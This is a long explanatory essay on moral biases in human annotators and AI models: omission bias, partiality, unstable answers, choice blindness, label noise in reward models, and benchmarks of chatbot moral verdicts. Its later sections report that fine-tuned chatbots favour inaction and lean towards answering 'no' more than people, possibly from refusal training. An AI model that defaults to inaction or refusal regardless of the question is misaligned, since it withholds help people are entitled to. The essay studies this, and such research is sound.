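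The vaccine case also fits poorly with the doctrine that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Charlotte Unruh argues that doing harm is harder to justify only when the behaviour, judged beforehand, raises someone's risk of harm, and a vaccine that halves a child's chance of dying lowers that risk. The doctrine also doesn't support a general preference for inaction, because failing to act can itself count as doing harm. Foot pointed out that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance, rather than just allowing someone else to spoil it.

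### Partiality and special obligations

Utilitarians hold that we should improve the lives of all sentient beings as much as possible. Caviola and Greene ask in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* whether the theory or our intuitions are wrong when the two conflict. Partiality is an obvious example of such a conflict, since most people think a mother may save her own child before two strangers.

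Defenders of partiality say that relationships create obligations. Parents have taken responsibility for their children, and friends have reason to rely on each other. Someone who helped a friend only after checking that no stranger needed the help more would hardly be a friend. Critics reply that a stranger's suffering is just as bad as a loved one's, and that many arguments for partiality are really about efficiency. If a parent's help did more good elsewhere, those arguments would support helping others instead.

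Physical distance is a useful comparison because it often accompanies weaker relationships. Singer holds that distance makes no moral difference to our duty to help, and Kamm disagrees. *Singer vs Kamm on Distance* reports that both arguments rely on a premise that experiments by Nagel and Waldmann found to be false. The experiments therefore undermine both arguments, but they don't settle whether distance matters morally.

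Special obligations also justify only some kinds of partiality. A father may have a duty to rescue his daughter first, but this gives him no reason to think her theft less wrong than a stranger's. When an annotator decides which of two strangers an ambulance should reach first, sharing a nationality with one of them matters only if citizens have special duties to each other. That claim is much more controversial than the claim that parents have special duties to their children.

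### Moral heuristics

Sunstein (2005) argues that heuristics pervade moral judgement and cause errors that people can recognise without accepting any contentious moral view. People judge a difficult case by asking whether it resembles a familiar wrong and, if it does, applying the rule that fits the familiar wrong.

Baron gives a similar account of how people come to apply rules too broadly. Students who learn that a parallelogram's area is base times height sometimes use the formula for other shapes because they have forgotten why it works. A child may learn "don't hurt people" after hitting a younger brother, and later apply the rule to a vaccination law that prevents far more harm than it causes. Parents are also more likely to give a moral lesson after a harmful act than after a failure to help, which could explain why the rule covers acts better than omissions.

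The comparison with geometry is also weak because people agree on what a formula for area should calculate, and so can see when it goes wrong, but disagree about the purpose of a rule against harm. If the rule is meant to reduce suffering, applying it to the vaccination law is a mistake, but if it is meant to stop people from using others for their own ends, the law needs a closer look. Opponents of utilitarianism can also make the reverse argument, that cost-benefit thinking is a heuristic that usually works but sometimes fails.

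*Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules* (2005) raises the different objection that people maintain moral rules deliberately, even if the rules began as automatic emotional reactions. A rule that someone has considered and kept is therefore different from a shortcut they use without noticing.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer belongs to a school that stresses how often heuristics produce sensible judgements in the real world. In *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong*, Sunstein (2005) replies that moral heuristics still lead to moral errors. Both can be right, since a rule that usually works can sometimes fail. Baron adds that a rule's survival doesn't show that it is good, because evolution favours whatever spreads. He also cites a study in which people without such decision biases were at least as successful and wealthy as those with them, although the researchers didn't examine whether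 those without the biases behaved worse morally.

Colombo treats the distinction between doing and allowing harm as a useful heuristic. He thinks that in ordinary cases it reliably identifies people who are especially responsible for harm, but that it is less reliable in cases that are unusual or lack detail. Trolley problems are unusual, and a three-line story leaves out much that a witness would know. Researchers who rely on such cases may therefore be studying the distinction where it is least reliable.

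A developer can treat a wording effect as an error without taking a side in these disputes, provided the wordings are equivalent. A general correction for omission bias requires a view on whether people have a stronger claim to be left alone than to be helped. Correcting for in-group bias requires a view on which relationships create obligations and how strong those obligations are.

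## Do people give the same moral answer twice?

Usually they do, except on hard cases. When researchers repeat a moral question within days or weeks, people almost never change their answer to an easy case, but on hard cases they depart from their usual answer, often 10% to 20% of the time. Much of this variation is probably noise, though some may come from people working out what they think. Averaging repeated answers won't remove any part of the variation that leans in one direction.

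### The same dilemmas a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five, and asked them again about a week later. They changed the characters' names in between so that fewer people would recognise the stories. Participants rated each sacrifice from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not).

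About half of the ratings (49%) changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from favouring the sacrifice to opposing it or the reverse. Between 8% and 20% of people reversed their verdict, depending on the dilemma. These reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points on the seven-point scale. We can expect about this much switching in a framing experiment even if the wording stays the same.

Psychologists usually measure stability with a test-retest correlation, which is 1 if people's first answers perfectly predict their second and 0 if they don't predict them at all. Here it was 0.66. On the standard interpretation, about a third of the variation in people's ratings was temporary. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found correlations between 0.44 and 0.82 in earlier studies of other moral questionnaires, so answers to sacrificial dilemmas are not obviously less stable.

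### Who should get the kidney?

Engineers more often ask people to choose between two options than to rate one. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, the patients differed in years of life they would gain, time spent waiting, number of elderly dependents, how much they could work afterwards and how obese they were. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared repeatedly, with the patients and features in a new order. Many participants dropped out, so the results come from 19 of the 30 people recruited for one experiment and 52 of the 82 recruited for the other.

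Response stability is how often a person made their more common choice when repeatedly choosing between the same two patients. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people were about 99% stable. On pairs that divided the participants, average stability was between 86% and 90%, so people departed from their usual choice 10% to 14% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a wider range of 10% to 18%.

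These percentages make people look steadier than they are. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give different answers on two independent occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Someone who chose by coin toss at each of ten showings would score about 62% on average, not 50%, because whichever patient they picked more often would count as their usual choice.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the larger experiment, participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Choices that departed from a person's usual one also took longer. For one pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice.

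The closeness of the choice explained more of the instability. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, then used the weights to score both patients. People changed their answers more often when the two scores were nearly equal. They may have been indifferent, in which case their view was stable and only the forced choice varied. The choice would still matter to the patients, though. Close cases are also the most useful ones for learning human values, because they reveal how people trade one consideration against another.

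In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with more people and eight features, including past violent crimes and drinking habits. Each of the 404 participants completed three to five sessions and saw six of the pairs twice per session. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. About a thousand other people started the study but failed attention checks or completed too few sessions. Those who remained were probably more conscientious than average, so ordinary annotators may be less consistent.

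### Moral learning or noise?

A person may change an answer because their attention lapsed or because they started to weigh things differently. To look for the second kind of change, both kidney studies fitted a separate statistical model to each session's choices. They then compared the models using model stability, which is how often the models from two sessions pick the same patient across a large set of new pairs. Keswani and colleagues also corrected this measure for chance agreement and found that it fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12).

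Boerstler and colleagues provide two useful comparisons, here from their larger experiment.

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two sessions of the same person | 80% |
| Two different people | 73% |
| Two sessions of a simulated person who always follows one rule | 89% |

The simulated person never changes their mind, so the 11% disagreement in the last row comes from fitting models to so few choices. The remaining disagreement in real people, about nine points, could come from changed priorities or from inconsistency, which also makes a model harder to fit. People agreed with themselves only six points more than with strangers. This somewhat understates the difference, because the researchers used all of a person's sessions when they compared different people, and those models contain less error.

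In the study by Keswani and colleagues, people with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been learning what mattered to them, since people often start with a complicated way of choosing and simplify it with practice. Or they may have been tired after a couple of hundred comparisons and looked only at the one or two features they cared about most. Their latest choices are the best guide to their values if they were learning, but their earliest choices are if they were tired. The choices look the same in both cases, so the researchers want annotators to give reasons as well.

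About 150 participants kept changing both their answers and the features they weighed. They answered faster than people whose answers varied but who kept weighing the same features. When the researchers trained a separate neural network on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for these participants than for the most stable group. The gap was 5 points with a single language model trained on everyone's choices.

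Much of that gap is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual choice 20% of the time, even a model that has learned their usual choices perfectly will be wrong 20% of the time. The higher error rate therefore shows that people who answer inconsistently are hard to predict, not that the model has learned their values wrongly. Better evidence of drift is that in three of four tests, errors for the least stable group became more common as time passed after training.

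Neither study lasted longer than about two weeks, and this kind of drift matters more over months than days. The participants were also laypeople who knew that no patient's life depended on their answers.

### Answers with no preference behind them

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions barely predicted their answers to the same questions months later. He concluded that many of them had no opinion. People answer anyway, to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes.

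When a preference is constructed, the person does care about something relevant, but their answer depends on what comes to mind. One sign is that people may choose A over B but rate B higher when they judge the two separately.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sorts annotators' answers into four types. Each example comes from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, and involves one person rating the same reply more than once.

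| Type | What lies behind the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A friendly reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the question, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not yet settled | A reply agreeing that insurrection leaders are not good people, rated 63 and 85 |

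To see how common inconsistency is, the researchers counted how often one person rated two very similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This happened in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot would be.

Neither number is reliable. A broader search of PRISM, reported in an appendix, found a share of 55%. The PluriHarms ratings cover only seven pairs of requests, and four of the pairs differ in ways that should affect the ratings. For example, one request asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and its partner asks about teenagers. On the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for dangerous instructions about a nuclear reactor and 0 to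 a reworded version. These ratings are better evidence of how wording affects people's answers than of how their answers change over time.

The researchers also classified 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different ratings to the same exchange. They counted 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. Forty-four cases are too few to estimate how common each type is, and because the sample contains only inconsistent answers, it can't show how many annotators in general have no preference. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly care about the content. They classified ratings of a greeting as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to prefer one score to another, but they didn't know what the annotator was thinking.

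The most important claim in PluriHarms is that less consistent annotators tend to rate requests as less harmful. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. If inconsistent answers were only noise, the two averages should have been similar.

However, the researchers measured consistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, relative to a random selection of that person's ratings. An annotator who gives 95 to every request about self-harm counts as very consistent. One who gives 90 to a request for methods and 30 to a request for safety advice counts as less consistent, even if they would repeat both ratings exactly. The more lenient annotators may therefore have been drawing finer distinctions, and a developer who removed them would lose their point of view.

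The same problem affects the finding that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators. Panels that small disagree by chance, so some verdicts would flip even if the researchers removed half of the annotators at random. In an appendix, they count 17 flipped verdicts when only the more consistent half can serve on a panel and 11 when only the less consistent half can, but they don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. They also don't establish whether filtering produces a better reward model.

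They discuss several objections. One is that annotators are not paying attention. They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and the slower answers in the kidney experiment support this. Another objection is that a richer statistical model could give each annotator a separate reliability score. That would help with noise, but a single score can't distinguish an answer with no preference behind it from one that depends on the wording, and the two need different treatment. They concede more to the objection that nobody knows how common these problems are in practice or how much they harm the finished system. Some developers may also come to rely less on human ratings, though they would still need human judgements to decide what counts as safe or acceptable.

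### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also fail to notice that an answer isn't the one they gave, an effect known as choice blindness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment on the effect, from 2005. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, then explained their choice while looking at the photograph. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they hadn't chosen. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time.

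In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. A hidden slip of paper then reversed two of the statements, so that someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to. When participants read their answers aloud and explained them, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unambiguously for the opposite of their original view at least once. People missed 31% of the reversals even when their original rating was at either end of the scale.

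These people may have had moral views but sensibly inferred that the altered answers were their own. *Depolarizing American voters* suggests that people treat a completed form as evidence of what they think, because a series of large mistakes on a simple questionnaire seems unlikely. American voters corrected only 12% of altered answers when a magic trick changed a paper survey, but 41% in another experiment, perhaps because it was easier to suspect a fault there. People also seem to keep some trace of their original opinion. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar experiment in Argentina, in which people were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change.

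Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to RLHF. Fifty annotators each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. For four of each annotator's pairs, the page that asked for their reasons showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The annotators did not object to 91% of these swaps. One annotator preferred a reply about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other reply, which says that Lucifer is a planet.

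Nobody secretly swaps answers in ordinary annotation, so 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The annotators also saw only one reply when they explained their choice, and had little reason to remember the other. In 34.5% of the swaps, their explanation fitted the reply they had chosen, and in 21% it fitted the substitute. Most of the remaining explanations were too vague to match to either. The narrower lesson is that asking annotators to explain their choices is a poor way to catch recording errors.

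Choosing may create some of the preference that researchers later measure. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites evidence that people like an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it. If so, a person who gives the same answer twice may do so partly because giving it the first time strengthened their preference for it.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

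Wu also tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Before training, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in about 161,000 comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic. Wu measured the strength of the signal as the average difference between the model's scores for the chosen and rejected replies in a separate, unaltered test set. For a small model, this difference halved when 16% of the labels were reversed. For a model about 23 times larger, it halved at 33%.

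Developers often check a reward model's accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the reply that annotators chose. The damage hardly affected this measure. With 30% of the labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 4.5 percentage points.

Under the Boltzmann-rational formula, reversing labels at random shrinks the inferred gap between two replies, but it can't change which one scores higher unless more than half of the labels are reversed. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer reply A to reply B. With β set to 1, the learner infers that A is better by 1.39 units. If 30% of the labels are then reversed at random, A wins 62% of the comparisons (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), and the inferred gap shrinks to 0.49 units. A test that checks only which reply scores higher would miss this change, because A is still ahead.

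A smaller gap still does harm, because other errors in the model can more easily outweigh it. For each of 200 prompts, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies, then evaluated the chosen replies with a model trained on the unaltered labels. The more labels were wrong, the less the selection improved the replies. With half of the labels reversed, there was no improvement at all, as expected from labels that contain no information. Yet even this model gave its selected replies higher scores as the number of options grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the replies were steadily improving.

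It also matters which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest left much of it intact. This is worrying because people's answers are least stable on close calls. But Wu reversed all the close comparisons, and an annotator who couldn't decide would reverse only about half, so real indecision should do less damage. The larger model was also less affected than the smaller one, and commercial reward models are usually larger still.

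### When instability leans one way

Like any shared bias, instability that leans one way persists however many annotators answer, and it can reverse a majority. Errors that are equally common in both groups are less harmful. Suppose that, on reflection, 60 of 100 annotators would favour option A and 40 would favour B. If everyone gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, A still wins, with an average of 56 votes (48 from its supporters and eight by mistake from B's).

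Now suppose that something about the question makes A's supporters choose B 20% of the time but never affects B's supporters. A receives 48 votes and loses, which is a worse result than before, even though only 12 answers are wrong instead of 20 and the annotators look more reliable.

People can also favour an option because of its position when they have no preference between the options. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson that Wu cites, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason. A learner trained on these choices would infer a difference in quality. Researchers can prevent this by shuffling the positions, as both kidney studies did, which turns the effect of position into random noise. But they can only do this for influences they know about.

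Repeating a question will not reveal a bias that affects every answer in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative, when the designers also meant supportive. That annotator could give identical ratings in every session, and so pass any test of stability, while answering a different question from the one the designers intended.

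## Do AI systems trained on human judgements share these biases?

AI systems trained on human judgements share these biases to some extent, but they don't simply copy them. Several chatbots favour inaction more strongly than people do, and many also tend to answer "no" regardless of what "no" would mean, which people barely do. Most of the evidence comes from models released between 2023 and early 2026, and some of it depends on how researchers asked the questions.

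### Favouring inaction and saying "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1. In the first study, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered 22 dilemmas. Nine were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The other 13 set costs and benefits against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide.

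In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than the human participants. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than the participants. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, adds that this happened whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Strict rule-following therefore can't explain the models' preference for inaction.

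A preference for inaction is easy to confuse with a habit of answering "no", because most questions ask whether to do something. Suppose your roommate has a serious problem and you have an important call. The table shows how three kinds of respondent would answer four versions of a question about this situation.

| Situation | Question | Wants to help | Prefers inaction | Always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
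| Already on the call | Do you leave to help? | Yes | No | No |
| Already on the call | Do you stay on the call? | No | Yes | No |
| With the roommate before the call | Do you go to the call? | No | No | No |
| With the roommate before the call | Do you stay with the roommate? | Yes | Yes | No |

The second study, with 474 people, used reworded dilemmas to look for both patterns. The models again showed a stronger omission bias than people, and most also leaned towards "no", so reversing the question could reverse their advice. The third study, with 491 people, found the same two biases in everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the lean towards "no" on these conflicts, measured as the gap between "yes" and "no", averaged 4.6 percentage points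 in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models.

A preference for inaction can also look like altruism. One question was about a job you hate but that helps many people. On questions like this, participants chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before. A researcher who asked only "Do you stay?" would have concluded that the models were almost perfectly altruistic.

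### Did the models learn this from human text?

A fourth study by Cheung and colleagues suggests that both biases come from training a model to be a chatbot, rather than from imitating human writing. The study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only gone through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, presumably including text that judges acts more harshly than omissions. Another had also gone through fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The third, Centaur, had been fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments instead. The chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the other two versions showed neither.

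The pretrained version did not show the omission bias, which suggests that human text alone isn't enough to produce it. The researchers conclude that chatbot fine-tuning probably produced both biases. Annotators may have passed on their own omission bias, but they may instead have liked cautious answers, or training a model to turn down harmful requests may have taught it to say "no" more widely. Comparing finished models can't show which stage of fine-tuning was responsible, so these explanations are guesses.

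Maier told Dolan that having people rate a model's replies is not enough to detect or prevent such biases. An annotator who reads one piece of advice can't tell that the model would have given the opposite advice if the user had asked whether to stay instead of whether to leave.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about cognitive biases in general. They fine-tuned two open models that had ended up with different biases, OLMo and T5, each on its own data and on the other's. They measured 32 biases, 30 of them with a test set from Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same data, which suggests that pretraining influenced the biases more than the fine-tuning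 data did.

Both findings can be true, because a bias that barely shows in a pretrained model can still depend on what the model learned in pretraining. On three biases that Itzhak and colleagues report in detail, the pretrained versions of OLMo and T5 scored between −0.03 and 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. After the models' original fine-tuning, the scores ranged from −0.32 to 0.53. Chatbot training may likewise have brought out something that Llama had already picked up from human text. Centaur is some evidence against this, since it was also fine-tuned and showed neither bias, but its training data came from people's choices and may have pulled it towards human behaviour.

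The evidence on both sides is thin. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of a single model, and Itzhak and colleagues used small models and mostly tested biases that have little to do with morality.

### Omission bias across more models

*OMIT the Action* extends the test to 218 dilemmas, each written as paired frames like those about the injured deer. The researchers report how often each model chooses inaction in both frames (the omission bias rate), action in both (the action bias rate) or the same outcome in both (the frame-consistent rate). The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

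| Model | Inaction in both frames | Action in both frames | Same outcome in both frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

In the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the larger model showed less omission bias than the smaller one. Three pairs are too few to establish a general pattern, and the models in a pair may also differ in their training. A low omission bias rate doesn't guarantee consistency. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate but favoured action in both frames so often that it was less consistent than Llama 3.1 70B. Five other models had omission bias rates between 6% (GPT-4o) and 25% (GLM-4.6), with Grok 4.3 at 12% and Claude Sonnet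 4.5 at 18%.

These rates describe unusually hard cases. The researchers started with 657 usable pairs and had a language model answer each one as five moral philosophers, including a utilitarian and a Kantian. They kept a pair only if at least two of these roles consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models averaged 30% on the kept pairs and about 12% on a sample of the discarded ones. No people answered the dilemmas, so the benchmark can't show whether models are more biased than humans.

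A more serious problem is that "no" always means inaction. The deer question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" in one frame and "Will you stop your friend?" in the other. These correspond to the first and third rows of the roommate table, where someone who prefers inaction and someone who always says "no" give identical answers. Some of what the benchmark counts as omission bias may therefore be a tendency to say "no". GPT-4o's low score fits this explanation, because *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheung and colleagues, reports that it was the only model that didn't lean towards "no". But this is weak evidence, since their later study of Reddit conflicts found some tendency to say "no" in all four models. Adding the other two rows of the table to the benchmark would distinguish the two tendencies.

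### Can a prompt remove the bias?

The OMIT researchers also tried four instructions that anyone could add to a question. The table gives averages for the eight models.

| Instruction | Inaction in both frames | Action in both frames | Same outcome in both frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
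| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Thinking step by step halved the omission bias rate, but only about half of that reduction came from more consistent answers. The rest came from answers that shifted to action bias. In the most extreme case, the smaller Gemma model, the omission bias rate fell from 55% to 10% while the action bias rate rose from 1% to 23%. A developer who measured only omission bias would therefore overestimate the improvement.

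The instruction to state a principle raised the smaller Llama model's omission bias rate from 49% to 90%, which is obscured by the average across all eight models. In the other seven, the average rate fell from 27% to 11%, about as much as it fell when they reasoned step by step.

Surprisingly, asking the model to imagine the reversed default made things worse, even though this is close to asking it to check itself against the other frame. The researchers suggest that the order of the steps is the cause. The two harmful instructions ask for a tentative answer first, and a model that starts with "no" may then use its reasoning to justify that answer. The two helpful instructions put the reasoning before any answer.

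The researchers also examined whether moral principles explained the effect of step-by-step reasoning. In 517 cases, a model had chosen inaction in both frames and then answered again after reasoning step by step. The model became consistent in 52% of these cases, stayed with inaction in 34% and switched to action in both frames in 14%. Language about principles appeared in 61% of the cases that became consistent and 62% of those that switched to action, so mentioning a principle evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it evenly.

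### How much depends on the answer format?

Some published findings about the moral preferences of language models depend on how the answer options were labelled. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, had models choose who should die when a self-driving car's brakes fail. He found that their choices broadly matched people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced his results for a small Llama 2 chatbot with 50,000 scenarios. When they changed only the option labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the chatbot chose (B) almost every time it gave a valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

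A preference for a label can look like a moral preference because Takemoto's scenarios spread the victims' characteristics unevenly across the labels. Suppose the option that spares the younger people is labelled (B) in 60% of scenarios. A model that always answers (B) will then spare the young 60% of the time and appear to value youth. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, they found that some models chose at random on several characteristics. Small changes to the prompt could shift the preferences of every model they tested.

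This objection means that a single question format is never enough, but it doesn't invalidate the work by Cheung and colleagues, who reworded their questions so that "no" sometimes meant acting.

Forcing a choice can also misrepresent a model's view. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked them to agree or disagree that someone should, or should not, take an action. In one, a repairman who can't afford surgery for his daughter could easily rob a store. A model that agrees with "should" 25% of the time ought to agree with "should not" about 75% of the time, unless it rejects both statements because it thinks many of the actions are allowed but not required. Human coders found that view in only one of 198 answers.

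| Models | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% |
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% | 47% |

A sum below 100% means the models disagreed too often, which resembles the tendency to say "no". The small open models did this most, though they may have overlooked the word "not". The Chinese models agreed slightly too often, so not all models tend to reject whatever the question proposes.

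The coders also checked 102 answers that counted as support for the action under the forced choice, and judged that 39 did not really support it. In 25 of those, the model's reasoning opposed the action. The models had to choose before giving reasons, which may explain some of the contradictions. Some of the measured instability is therefore real, and some comes from allowing only two answers.

Models' moral verdicts are also unstable when people describe their own problems. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum. Small edits to the text flipped 7.5% of verdicts, hardly more than the verdicts varied when the text was unchanged. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. Some of those flips may be reasonable, because a neutral retelling can remove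 clues about the narrator's attitude. As with people, the verdicts changed most on ambiguous cases.

### Blaming machines and favouring groups

People often blame a machine more than a human for the same accident. Chu, Liu and colleagues (*Road Rage Against the Machine*, 2026) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do too. In their first study, a partly automated car kills a pedestrian after a mistake by either the human driver or the automated system. They ran about 90 separate chats per version and compared the models' 1-to-10 ratings with those of 325 Chinese participants in an earlier experiment.

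| Judgement | Extra points for the machine, people | Extra points for the machine, GPT-4 | d, people | d, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Causal responsibility | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

Measured by d, GPT-4's bias looks two to four times as large as people's. In points, it was somewhat larger for blame and smaller for causal responsibility. The two measures differ because d divides the gap by the variation in answers, and GPT-4's answers varied much less from chat to chat than people's did from person to person. So an effect size from repeated chats with one model can't be compared directly with one from a sample of people.

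GPT-3.5 showed no reliable difference in this study. A third study used a new crash story that was unlikely to be in the training data. Both models and a new group of people judged the machine more harshly, so the models were probably not just repeating published results. It is less clear whether the asymmetry is a bias. People may reasonably hold an advanced technology to a higher standard. Also, the first study's question about the machine covered its manufacturer too, so the study compared a person with a company.

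There is less evidence on in-group bias. A chatbot has no nationality or race, so in-group bias can only mean favouring the groups its annotators belong to, or a group the prompt assigns to it. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models on four dilemmas involving protected attributes, which are characteristics covered by discrimination law. Every model favoured some groups over others, but the favoured groups depended on the model and the dilemma. Open-source models showed stronger preferences for marginalised groups. It is hard to explain this as majority-group annotators passing on a preference for their own group. It may instead reflect efforts to train the models not to discriminate.

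### Are newer models less biased?

Recent models probably give mostly consistent verdicts when a dilemma is simply reworded. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 with and without the setting that makes them reason before answering. Each model gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs of dilemmas. Ten pairs are too few to measure the rate precisely, and the newest models in the study by Elkins and Chun still shifted when "should" became "should not".

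Madur also wrote ten stories in three versions that differed only in a detail such as a person's race, religion or age. Without reasoning, DeepSeek changed its verdict between versions of three stories, and GPT-5.5 did so for two. With reasoning, each did so for one. Claude and Gemini each changed their verdict for one story, with or without reasoning. The test doesn't show which groups the models favoured.

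Reasoning changed 1% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. The effect was much larger in an older comparison, *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* GPT-4o recommended diverting the trolley in 41.5% of 1,000 requests, while o1-mini, which reasons before answering, did so in 99.2%. For pushing the man off the footbridge, the figures were 0% and 40.1%. Each question was framed in only one way, so o1-mini may have given more weight to saving five people or may just have been more inclined to act.

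There seem to be no published tests of moral bias in the strongest models of late 2026. Older models showed less omission bias when they were larger or reasoned before answering, so newer systems may well do better. But action bias rose with step-by-step reasoning, which is a reason to check the rates of both biases.

### Would a less biased model decide better?

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) questions two assumptions behind attempts to remove cognitive biases from language models. One is that the biases do no good, although many are shortcuts that serve people well in ordinary situations. The other is that a model without them would be neutral. If a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and could swerve into one, neither never swerving nor always saving the larger number is a neutral policy.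 Developers could keep only the biases that work well in practice, but somebody would have to decide what counts as working well, and the answer varies between situations and cultures.

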